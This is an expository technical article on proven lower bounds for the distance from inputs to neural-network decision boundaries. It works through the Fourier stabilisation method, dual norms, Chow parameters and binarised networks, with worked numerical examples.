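# Formal guarantees on distance to decision boundaries in trained neural networks

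## What is the distance from an input to a decision boundary?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or a row of yes-or-no facts about a computer file, and assigns it to one of several classes. Each possible list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the classifier divides that space into regions belonging to different classes. A very small change can move an input close to the border of its region into another class. Attackers exploit this, for example by editing a few features of a malicious file so that it gets past a detector that caught the original.

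Testers can search by trial for changes to an input that alter the network's decision. A proof that no change below a certain size alters the decision gives a stronger result, a formal guarantee on distance. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021) introduced one route to such guarantees in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*. They recompute the weights of single neurons after training so that inputs lie further from each neuron's boundary on average. The effect depends on how "distance" and "average" are defined.

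### Neurons, layers and boundaries

A neuron is the basic unit of a network. It has one number, a weight, for each entry of its input, and one further number, the bias, which acts as a threshold. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and threshold θ, the neuron multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products to get w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. In the simplest case its output, or decision, is

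h(x) = sign(w·x − θ),

that is, +1 when the weighted sum exceeds the threshold and −1 when it falls short. (Many authors add a bias b instead of subtracting θ; then b = −θ.) The points where w·x = θ exactly form the neuron's decision boundary H. With two inputs H is a straight line, with three a flat plane, and with more a hyperplane, the flat surface that has one dimension fewer than the space around it.

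A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same input, and a network passes each layer's outputs to the next. Between layers, networks usually apply a gentler function than the sign, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define the network's decision boundary as the set of points that have differently classified points arbitrarily close to them. For two classes i and j, these are the points where the two scores are equal, which Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write as f_i(x) = f_j(x) in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. With more than two classes, a tie between two of them is on the boundary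 only where no third class scores higher. A single neuron's boundary is always flat, but a network's boundary generally bends because its layers are not linear.

### Three ways to measure a change

Write δ for the change to an input, entry by entry. A norm turns δ into a single size:

- the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
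- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single absolute change.

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to one family, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p goes to infinity. The change (3, −4, 0) has size 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞.

The choice of norm depends on what an attacker can do. Raviv and colleagues work with features coded as +1 or −1 and concentrate on ℓ1, where flipping one feature has size 2 and erasing it, by setting it to 0, has size 1. Paiton and colleagues measure changes to images in ℓ2. In any norm, the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that brings the input to the boundary.

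### The formula for one neuron

For a single neuron there is an exact formula:

d_p(x, H) = |w·x − θ| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The numerator is how far the weighted sum is above or below the threshold. The denominator is the ℓq norm of the weights, where ℓq is the dual of the ℓp norm used to measure the change to the input. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) already used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm to place a plane between two sets of points.

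The dual norm appears because it is the most that a change of size 1 can shift the weighted sum. Under ℓ1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the changes to all entries can total at most 1 and an attacker does best to put the whole change on the entry with that weight. Under ℓ∞, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every entry by 1 at once. Under ℓ2, the best direction is along w.

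*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the full proof, which has two steps. The first step finds a lower bound on the distance. A change δ that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·(x + δ) = θ, so |w·δ| = |w·x − θ|. Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, so ‖δ‖_p is at least |w·x − θ| / ‖w‖_q. The second step constructs a point on the boundary at exactly that distance, so the lower bound is the distance from x to the boundary.

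A neuron with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and threshold θ = −1 receives the input x = (1, −1, 1). The weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which exceeds the threshold by 6, so the decision is +1.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight: 2 | 6/2 = 3 | (−2, −1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | 6/3 = 2 | (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
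| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 6/5 = 1.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) |

Each point in the last column has a weighted sum of −1, as required. The three distances describe the same input and the same neuron, so "distance 2" is ambiguous unless the norm is stated. The ℓ1 distance can also be read as the total change to individual features. Flipping the first entry and erasing the third gives (−1, −1, 0), which lies on the boundary, for a total change of 2 + 1 = 3. An attacker who can only flip entries needs two flips, for a total change of 4. The formula allows any real-valued change, so it gives a lower bound on the change that a more restricted attacker needs.

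### Bounds for a whole network

No such formula exists for a network with several layers, although the same definition of distance applies. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) defines the distance at a given input as the size of the smallest change to that input that changes the network's predicted class. Computing this distance exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete under the ℓ∞ norm, and the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Faster methods compute a provable lower bound on the distance instead.

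A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a photograph has a certified radius of 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 in the stated norm alters the class the network assigns to it. The boundary may be much further away, because the proof method may be loose.

Adversarial attacks give an upper bound on the distance. An attack searches for a small change to the input that alters the decision, and if it finds one of size 0.8, the distance is at most 0.8. Burfitt and colleagues use attacks this way. The lower bound for the photograph was 0.3, so its distance is between 0.3 and 0.8.

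A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's error responds to each input entry and moves every entry by the same amount in whichever direction raises the error. In networks trained well past their best test performance, they found that the computer often rounded this response to zero at points some way from the boundary. The attack then has no direction to follow, so its failure reflects the method as much as the position of the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness across the field. Researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it.

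The score gap, which is the difference between a network's highest and second-highest class scores, does not measure an input's distance to the decision boundary. It can be computed from a single run of the network, but it is a difference between outputs, and its size has no fixed relation to distances between inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, a 2024 paper, calls essentially this quantity class confidence. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, a gap of 2. Multiplying all the weights and biases of its last layer by ten changes the scores to 50, 30 and 10, a gap of 20. The softmax, a function that converts scores into shares adding up to one, now gives the top class practically 100 per cent instead of about 87. But any scores that were equal are still equal, so the boundary and every input's distance to it are unchanged.

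The same thing happens in the single neuron. Multiplying w and θ by ten turns the 6 in the example into 60, but ‖w‖_q also grows tenfold, so dividing by it gives the same distance as before. A network needs a corresponding divisor, and Lipschitz certificates use an upper limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input.

### One input, the average input, every input

A certified radius belongs to one given input. It holds for that photograph or that file, and a new input needs a new calculation.

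The guarantee behind Fourier stabilisation concerns robustness, which Raviv and colleagues define as the average distance from an input to the boundary when every combination of +1 and −1 is equally likely. They take the definition from *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), which studies the same uniform distribution. The average distance can change if the inputs follow a different distribution.

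It can also conceal a great deal. Return to the neuron with weights (2, −1, 2), and move its threshold from −1 to −1.02 so that no binary input falls exactly on the boundary. The ℓ1 distances of its eight possible inputs are

3.01, 2.01, 1.99, 1.01, 1.01, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01.

The eight distances average about 1.26. Although erasing one feature moves an input a distance of only 1, one well-chosen erasure changes the decision on three of the eight inputs, and two of them lie almost on the boundary. A neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) and threshold 0, which copies the first feature, has a distance of 1 for all eight inputs. Its average is lower than the first neuron's, but its smallest distance is a hundred times larger.

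A guarantee of some minimum distance for every input would remove this problem, but it is impossible without exceptions. On a line between inputs in two different classes, the decision must change somewhere, and points just before the change can be arbitrarily close to the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes this and adds an extra output for inputs that the network cannot certify, so that uncertified regions separate the ordinary classes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* instead covers only inputs whose score gap exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the guarantee holds. That threshold is in units of score, so the factor of ten from the earlier example would also multiply it by ten.

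*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the robustness of non-trivial classifiers cannot be certified. This is true for robustness at all points at once, and the paper is also right that proofs at selected points do not establish robustness across the whole space. However, its conclusion does not rule out a proof of robustness at one particular input.

Because there are finitely many binary inputs, their smallest distance to a decision boundary can be greater than zero, but it cannot be large in ℓ1. If a classifier gives different decisions on two binary inputs, we can turn one into the other by flipping features one at a time, and at some step a single flip must change the decision. Suppose we instead erase that feature by setting it to 0, halfway between its two values. The resulting decision must differ from the decision before the flip or the one after it,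 so at least one of those two inputs changes class after a single erasure. Raviv and colleagues cite a similar earlier result that guarding every input against even one erasure is impossible unless the designer adds redundancy.

### A stable decision can be wrong

The distance to a decision boundary does not depend on whether the classifier's label is correct. A malware detector that labels every file harmless has no decision boundary, so no change to a malicious file can alter its label, but it never catches any malware. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

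Diochnos and colleagues distinguish the possible meanings by what the decision on the altered input is compared with. Comparing it with the decision on the original input gives the distance to the decision boundary. Comparing it with the true class of the altered input gives the distance to the nearest actual error. The two distances agree if the classifier was right about the original input and small changes never alter the true class. Both conditions are often reasonable for a photograph that still looks the same to a person. Neither holds in general, and Diochnos and colleagues found that the two definitions give significantly different results for some simple learning problems.

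Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change up to a stated size. At size zero, it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least the stated size is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack limited to that size gives an upper bound, the share that the network still classifies correctly, since a better attack might cause more errors.

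Paiton and colleagues report figures of the second sort for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured distances by attack, in ℓ2 with pixel values between 0 and 1, on 100 test images that both networks classify correctly. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy falls from 95.25 per cent on unaltered images to 51.43 per cent under changes of size 0.1, 1.91 per cent at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. The other network had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images among the training examples. Its accuracy is lower on unaltered images, at 90.83 per cent, but falls more slowly, to 86.29 per cent at 0.1, 65.4 per cent at 0.5 and 36.33 per cent at 1. Distances vary widely even for this network, since the attack succeeds within 0.1 on a few images but finds nothing below 1 on others.

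## How can a trained neuron's weights be recomputed to move its boundary away?

On binary inputs, neurons with different weights can make the same decisions. For example, a neuron with three inputs of ±1, weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) and threshold 0 always follows the majority of its inputs, because any two of its weights add up to more than the third. A neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) and the same threshold does too. The two neurons agree on all eight possible inputs, but their boundaries are different planes, and the inputs lie at different distances from each.

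Fourier stabilisation uses this freedom after training. Raviv and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021, with malware detectors and similar security tools in mind. It takes the neuron's decisions as given and computes the weights that maximise the inputs' average distance from the boundary. The solution depends on the norm and is simplest under ℓ1.

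### The optimisation problem

Let h(x) = sign(w·x − θ) be the trained neuron, and let v and μ be candidate new weights and a candidate new threshold. Raviv and colleagues score each candidate by its signed average distance,

E[h(x)(v·x − μ)] / ‖v‖_q,

where E stands for the average over all 2ⁿ inputs with entries of ±1. The factor h(x) is the original neuron's decision. If the candidate makes the same decision on x, the product h(x)(v·x − μ) is positive, and dividing it by ‖v‖_q gives the distance from x to the new boundary. If the candidate makes the opposite decision, the same distance counts as negative. Without the sign, a candidate could score well by putting inputs far from the boundary on the wrong side.

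Rescaling v and μ together does not move the boundary, so we need only consider weights with ‖v‖_q = 1. Under ℓ1, the task is therefore to maximise E[h(x)(v·x − μ)] over all weight vectors v whose largest absolute entry is 1.

### From 2ⁿ inputs to n + 1 numbers

With 100 features the average runs over about 10³⁰ inputs. The Fourier expansion of the neuron's decisions reduces it to 101 numbers.

A Boolean function, in this setting, takes inputs of ±1 and returns ±1. Its Fourier expansion is a polynomial that agrees with it on every such input and in which no variable appears squared. For the majority of three inputs the expansion is

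h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

At the input (1, 1, −1), for instance, the terms sum to ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, the majority decision. Every Boolean function has exactly one expansion of this kind, as the workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove. Each term is the product of some subset S of the inputs, multiplied by a coefficient ĥ(S), which is the average of h(x) times that product. The empty subset gives the constant term ĥ_∅, which is the average decision E[h(x)].

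The products have a convenient property. If we multiply two different ones together, at least one input x_i is left over, and because x_i is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, the result averages to zero. A product multiplied by itself is always 1. So if we multiply the expansions of two functions f and g and take the average, only the matching terms survive:

E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ_S f̂(S)ĝ(S).

This is Plancherel's identity. To apply it, let f be the neuron's decision h, and let g be the expression v·x − μ. The second is already its own Fourier expansion, with coefficient v_i on each x_i, coefficient −μ on the empty product and zero on everything else. Therefore

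E[h(x)(v·x − μ)] = ĥ₁v₁ + … + ĥₙvₙ − ĥ_∅μ = ĥ·v − ĥ_∅μ.

The numbers ĥ_i = E[x_i h(x)] are the neuron's Chow parameters, and many authors count ĥ_∅ among them. Higher terms, such as −½x₁x₂x₃ in the majority function, drop out because v·x − μ has nothing to match them. (Averaging h(x)(v·x − μ) term by term gives the same formula without the identity, because the expression is linear.)

The exact values of these n + 1 numbers, ĥ_∅ and the ĥ_i, distinguish a threshold neuron's decision function from every other Boolean function. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, 2012) recalls this result from 1961 and gives an algorithm that approximately reconstructs a neuron from the numbers. Stabilisation avoids this reconstruction problem because its aim is a distant boundary, not a copy of the original neuron.

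### Why the threshold stays fixed

If both v and μ are free, the problem usually has no solution. For example, if the weights stay at (1, 0.6, 0.5) but the threshold rises to 1.5, the decision is +1 only when all three inputs are +1, which gives a weighted sum of 2.1; the next highest sum is 1.1. One of the eight input combinations gets +1 and the other seven get −1, so the average decision ĥ_∅ is −0.75, and the objective is ĥ·v + 0.75μ. Each unit added to μ raises the objective by 0.75, so the objective has no upper limit.

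With v = (1, 1, 1) and μ = 100, the new neuron is useless because it outputs −1 for every input, yet its signed average distance is still 75.75. The average is high because seven inputs lie very far from the boundary on the correct side and only one lies very far from it on the wrong side.

Capping μ would not help much. The objective is linear in μ, so whenever ĥ_∅ is not zero, the best μ is the largest or smallest value the cap allows. Raviv and colleagues therefore hold the threshold at its trained value θ and optimise over the weights alone. The term −ĥ_∅θ is then constant, so they only need to maximise ĥ·v.

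### The best weights under ℓ1

Under ℓ1 the constraint says only that no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value and that at least one must reach it. Each weight can therefore be set without regard to the others. The product ĥ_i v_i is at most |ĥ_i|, and it reaches that value when v_i has size 1 and the same sign as ĥ_i. Adding up over all features gives

ĥ·v ≤ |ĥ₁| + … + |ĥₙ| = ‖ĥ‖₁,

with equality for

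w*_i = sign(ĥ_i).

That completes the proof. The sizes of the Chow parameters determine how high the score gets, but only their signs enter the weights.

Raviv and colleagues prove a lemma that ĥ_i has the same sign as the trained weight w_i, so the signs can be found without computing ĥ_i. An exact calculation of ĥ_i runs over all 2ⁿ inputs. Random sampling gives an estimate, but if ĥ_i is close to zero, it takes many samples to determine its sign.

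To see why, suppose w_i is positive and group the inputs into pairs that differ only in feature i. Going from x_i = −1 to x_i = +1 raises the weighted sum by 2w_i, so the decision either stays the same or changes from −1 to +1. If it stays the same, the two values of x_i h(x) in the pair cancel. If it changes, both values are +1 and the pair contributes 2. So ĥ_i cannot be negative, and it is positive if feature i changes the decision in at least one pair. The same argument with the signs reversed applies when w_i is negative.

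By the same count, the size of ĥ_i equals the share of pairs in which feature i changes the decision, called the feature's influence. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) states this equality for threshold functions in general. In the majority neuron, flipping one input changes the decision exactly when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. All three Chow parameters are therefore 0.5, even though the weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.5.

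The lemma needs a qualification, because a feature's weight can be too small to affect any decision. For example, with weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) and threshold 0, the first input always determines the output, so the Chow parameters are (1, 0, 0). The sign of ĥ₂ is then zero, although w₂ is positive. The solution is still optimal, because the objective does not depend on a weight whose Chow parameter is zero. Any value between −1 and 1 is equally good for that weight, so there is no longer a reason to prefer sign(w_i).

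### Keep the signs, raise the sizes

In the original scale of the weights, the procedure keeps each weight's sign and raises its magnitude to that of the largest weight. A neuron with weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −0.6) gets the weights (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8) and keeps its threshold. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero. The procedure takes one pass through the weights and needs no training data, sampling or retraining. Under ℓ1, it doesn't require computing Fourier coefficients either, despite its name.

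Under ℓ1, raising a neuron's smaller weights to the size of its largest makes the neuron harder to attack. Only the largest weight enters the divisor of the distance formula, so the divisor is unchanged. The numerator grows on average, because every feature now pushes the weighted sum with full strength in the same direction as before. The attacker has more features to choose from, but none is better than the one already available. Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change all the features at once, so every raised weight would help the attacker, and the best weights are different.

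The threshold has to be on the same scale as the weights. Raviv and colleagues state the solution with weights of ±1, which assumes the trained weights have already been divided by the largest of them, so the threshold must be divided by that weight too. Suppose the neuron that outputs +1 only when all three inputs are +1 is scaled up by ten, to weights (10, 6, 5) and threshold 15. Stabilisation gives (10, 10, 10) with threshold 15, or equivalently (1, 1, 1) with threshold 1.5, and both versions give the same outputs as the original. Replacing the weights by their signs but leaving the threshold at 15 would make the neuron output −1 for every input, because the weighted sum never exceeds 3.

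### Why the average distance cannot fall

The weights w* maximise the signed average distance, which counts some distances as negative. The ordinary average distance counts all of them as positive, so a separate argument has to show that it does not fall. Raviv and colleagues supply one that consists of two inequalities. Scale the neuron so that its largest weight is 1. Then

original average distance ≤ ‖ĥ‖₁ − ĥ_∅θ ≤ new average distance.

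The left-hand inequality uses the definition of h(x) as the sign of w·x − θ, which makes the distance |w·x − θ| equal to h(x)(w·x − θ) for every input. By Plancherel's identity, the average of this distance is ĥ·w − ĥ_∅θ. Since no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, ĥ·w is at most ‖ĥ‖₁.

The right-hand inequality concerns the new boundary. For every input x, |w*·x − θ| is at least h(x)(w*·x − θ), with equality when the new neuron agrees with the old one on x, because a number is never larger than its absolute value. Averaging over all inputs shows that the new average distance is at least ĥ·w* − ĥ_∅θ, and ĥ·w* equals ‖ĥ‖₁ by the choice of w*.

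The left-hand inequality also tells us how much improvement is certain. The gap between its two sides is

|ĥ₁|(1 − |w₁|) + … + |ĥₙ|(1 − |wₙ|),

so each feature contributes its influence times the amount by which its weight rises. For the neuron with weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) and threshold 1.5, each input changes the decision only when the other two are both +1, a quarter of the time. The certain gain is 0.25 × (0 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.225. Direct calculation over the eight inputs confirms it: the average distance rises from 1.65 to 1.875. A neuron gains nothing for certain if all the features that matter already have weights of the same size.

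Any gap in the right-hand inequality comes from changed decisions. For example, the neuron with weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) and threshold 0 has a certain gain of zero, because the two small weights belong to features without influence. Raising them to 1 turns the neuron into a majority vote and still increases the average distance from 1 to 1.5. The increase comes entirely from two of the eight inputs, (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), on which the new neuron reverses the old decision. The signed average stays at 1. A higher average distance is therefore an improvement only to the extent that the decisions stay the same, which the theorem does not guarantee. Raviv and colleagues bound the resulting loss of accuracy separately.

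### The majority neuron in numbers

All decisions survive in the majority neuron from the beginning, which has weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) and threshold 0. Its largest weight is 1, so each input's ℓ1 distance to the boundary is the absolute value of its weighted sum. Four of the eight inputs get the decision +1. The other four are the same inputs with all signs reversed, so they have the same distances.

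| Input | Distance with weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) | Distance with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1.1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The average rises by 0.45, the guaranteed gain of 0.5 × (0 + 0.4 + 0.5). The most exposed input, (−1, 1, 1), benefits greatly. Originally, the two smaller weights added up to only 0.1 more than the largest, so a tiny change could reverse the decision for this input.

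The input (1, 1, −1) moves closer to the boundary, from a distance of 1.1 to 1. Before stabilisation, the two largest weights supported its classification and the smallest opposed it, and equal weights remove that advantage. Whether stabilisation is worthwhile depends on how much an attacker can change an input. An attacker limited to changes of total size 0.95 could reverse the decision on half of the inputs before stabilisation and on none afterwards. With a limit of 1.05, the attacker could reverse it on half of them before and three quarters afterwards.

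Stabilisation does not help against an attacker who can only flip features from one binary value to the other. The original and stabilised neurons agree on every binary input, so reversing a decision takes the same number of flips as before. Stabilisation helps against changes that end between the two binary values, such as a partial change to one feature. For a single neuron with a ±1 output, it can change the number of flips only where it also changes decisions.

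### The difference from a support vector machine

A support vector machine, an older method of training a classifier, also moves a flat boundary away from points. It learns from labelled examples and finds the boundary whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible. Raviv and colleagues contrast this with stabilisation, which starts from an already trained neuron, does not use the training examples, and maximises the average distance over all binary inputs, including combinations of features that may never occur in practice.

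For the majority neuron, the two aims agree. The weights (1, 1, 1) give a smallest ℓ1 distance of 1, the largest possible for any boundary that preserves the neuron's decisions. The aims conflict for a neuron with four inputs, weights (2, 1, 1, 1) and threshold 0, which follows the first input unless the other three all oppose it. Stabilisation makes the weights equal, which raises the average distance from 1.125 to 1.5 but reduces the smallest distance from 0.5 to zero. In six of the sixteen input patterns, two inputs now cancel the other two, so the sum is zero and the pattern lies exactly on the boundary. A support vector machine trained on the sixteen patterns, with the neuron's decisions as labels, would keep the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, whether it measured distance in ℓ1 or ℓ2. A designer who cares most about the worst case would have reason to prefer it here.

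### The link to binarised networks

Stabilised weights all have the same size, so each is +1 or −1 times a common factor. Binarised neural networks already restrict weights, and usually the values passed between layers, to ±1 to save memory and computing time. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) reported that these networks could also be harder to attack, and Raviv and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps to explain this finding.

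Galloway and colleagues trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their largest ordinary network classified 17 per cent of the attacked images correctly, while a binarised network of the same width classified 78 per cent correctly. A third network, binarised but with a small learned scaling factor in its hidden layers, scored 16 per cent. Multiplying a neuron's output by a positive factor does not move its boundary, so the drop suggests that much of the 78 per cent did not come from a greater distance between the images and the boundaries. Galloway and colleagues warn that binarised networks without the factor can mask the gradients that the attack follows, creating a false sense of security.

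Training on attacked images gave a fairer comparison. After training with a stronger attack that takes 40 small steps, the largest scaled binarised network scored slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart for changes of 0.3 (85.6 against 85 per cent). The smallest scored well below its counterpart (67 against 80.2 per cent).

The theorem can only partly explain these results. It covers ℓ1 changes to inputs of ±1, whereas these attacks make ℓ∞ changes to pixel values. Galloway and colleagues also left the first layer's weights at full precision, and an attacker's changes reach that layer first.

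Later measurements cast doubt on a general rule. In *ARBiBench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared seven binarisation methods with an ordinary network of the same design, using five attack set-ups with full access to the network under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept on average 32 per cent of its clean accuracy under attack, and the binarised ones kept between 6 and 21 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in many more classes, the ordinary network kept 14 per cent and the binarised ones 27 to 51 per cent. Zhao and colleagues traced part of this reversal to the amount of training data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary network was more robust with 6,000 images per class, but the binarised network was more robust with 1,200. If the number of training images can change which network is more robust, weights of ±1 cannot fully explain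 the difference.

Binarisation has a clearer advantage for proofs because each neuron takes one of two values. Logic solvers can therefore check a binarised network exactly, and related programs can count the altered inputs that change its decision, as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Stabilising some neurons of an ordinary network does not give this benefit, since the rest of the network still computes with real numbers.

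### Work since 2021

Fourier stabilisation appears to have no published extension or independent replication, although Raviv and colleagues left several extensions open at the end of their paper. The lack of replication matters little for the theorem, because anyone can check the ℓ1 proof by hand in a few minutes, but the original paper remains the only evidence for the experimental results on whole networks.

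Raviv's later work refers to the method only in passing. *Private Inference in Quantized Models* (Deng, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023), which Raviv co-wrote, studies how a company can run its model on a customer's data while each side keeps part of its information private. It cites the 2021 paper, together with that of Galloway and colleagues, for the claim that restricting weights to ±1 brings resilience against adversarial changes. This claim is broader than the theorem, which covers only average ℓ1 distance for single neurons.

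Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to random noise. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) treats a deep network with inputs of ±1 as a Boolean function and examines whether small random noise changes its decision on a typical input. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) does a similar analysis for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. It uses the fact that if random flips rarely change a function's decisions, most of the weight in its Fourier expansion lies on products of few inputs. Neither paper recomputes any weights, and both study random noise rather than changes an attacker has chosen to alter the decision.

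## How does the choice of norm change the guarantee?

Raising all of a neuron's weights to the same size is best only when changes are measured in ℓ1, because the divisor in the distance formula then depends only on the largest weight. In every other norm, the divisor depends on all the weights, and the new weights are determined by the sizes of the Chow parameters, which the ℓ1 solution does not use.

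### The best weights in any norm

With the threshold fixed, the task is still to maximise ĥ·v, now subject to ‖v‖_q = 1. For p between 1 and infinity, Raviv and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising one expression while holding another constant. At the best point, no small change to v can raise ĥ·v without breaking the constraint. The two expressions must therefore respond to each weight in the same proportion λ:

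ĥ_i = λq · sign(v_i) |v_i|^(q−1) for every i.

So |v_i| is proportional to |ĥ_i|^(1/(q−1)), and because 1/p + 1/q = 1, the exponent 1/(q−1) equals p − 1. Rescaling to meet the constraint gives

w*_i = sign(ĥ_i) · (|ĥ_i| / ‖ĥ‖_p)^(p−1).

The signed average distance is then ‖ĥ‖_p − ĥ_∅θ. This is the maximum because, by Hölder's inequality, ĥ·v cannot exceed ‖ĥ‖_p ‖v‖_q. The proof that the ordinary average distance cannot fall also works for every p, with ‖ĥ‖_p in place of ‖ĥ‖₁. As before, the trained θ must first be divided by ‖w‖_q to put it on the same scale as the weights.

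The exponent p − 1 controls how unequal the new weights are. At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so every weight has size 1. At p = 2 it is one, so the new weights are the Chow parameters divided by their Euclidean length. If one Chow parameter is seven times another, the corresponding weights differ by a factor of 7 in ℓ2 and 49 in ℓ3.

In ℓ∞, the constraint now limits the sum of the absolute weights to 1, and the best choice is to put all the weight on the feature with the largest |ĥ_i|. That feature gets the weight sign(ĥ_i), and all the others get zero. If several features tie for the largest, sharing the weight among them is equally good. The theorem as printed in the 2021 paper gives the nonzero weight as |ĥ_i|, but the proof in its appendix correctly gives sign(ĥ_i). If the chosen feature has a Chow parameter of −0.6, its weight should be −1. The printed formula would give +0.6, which reverses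 the feature's effect and puts the weight on the wrong scale for the threshold.

Raviv and colleagues consider ℓ∞ less interesting because it drastically reduces accuracy, and they suggest only niche uses for any norm other than ℓ1, such as neural computation in hardware. They also say that if the inputs are Gaussian rather than ±1, every neuron is already stabilised. This is true in ℓ2 for a standard Gaussian, because the distribution is the same in all directions and so the averages E[x_i h(x)] are proportional to the trained weights. In ℓ1, however, the best weights would still be equal in size.

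### Estimating the Chow parameters

Outside ℓ1, the new weights depend on the sizes of the Chow parameters, which sampling can estimate without any training data. Draw m inputs at random, with each entry equally likely to be +1 or −1, run the neuron on them, and average x_i h(x) for each feature. Raviv and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to lie from the true value. For quantities between −1 and 1 it gives

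P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2).

For an error below 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so estimating one Chow parameter takes at least 2 ln(200)/0.01² samples, or about 106,000. The same samples can be used for every feature, but getting all n estimates within 0.01 at once takes 2 ln(200n)/0.01² samples. For the 961 features of Hidost, one of the malware data sets in the 2021 experiments, that is about 243,000. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

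An error of 0.01 can be large compared with the Chow parameters. By Plancherel's identity, the squares of all a neuron's Fourier coefficients add up to 1, so with 961 features the root-mean-square Chow parameter is at most 1/√961, or 0.032. In ℓ2, the errors directly affect the new weights. In ℓ∞ they matter less, because they can lead to the wrong choice of feature only when the largest parameters are within 0.02 of each other, and the wrong choice then lowers the signed average distance by at most 0.02. In any norm, the signs of the parameters match those of the trained weights, so they don't have to be estimated by sampling.

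### One neuron in three norms

A neuron with five inputs, weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and threshold 0 follows its first input unless the other four all oppose it. Flipping the first input changes the decision in 7/8 of cases, and flipping any one of the others changes it in 1/8, so ĥ = (7, 1, 1, 1, 1)/8. The table gives the average distance over all 32 inputs for the trained neuron and its three stabilised versions, in each of the three norms.

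| Weights | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.042 | 0.867 | 0.446 |
| Stabilised for ℓ1: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.875 | 0.839 | 0.375 |
| Stabilised for ℓ2: (7, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√53 | 1 | 0.962 | 0.636 |
| Stabilised for ℓ∞: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

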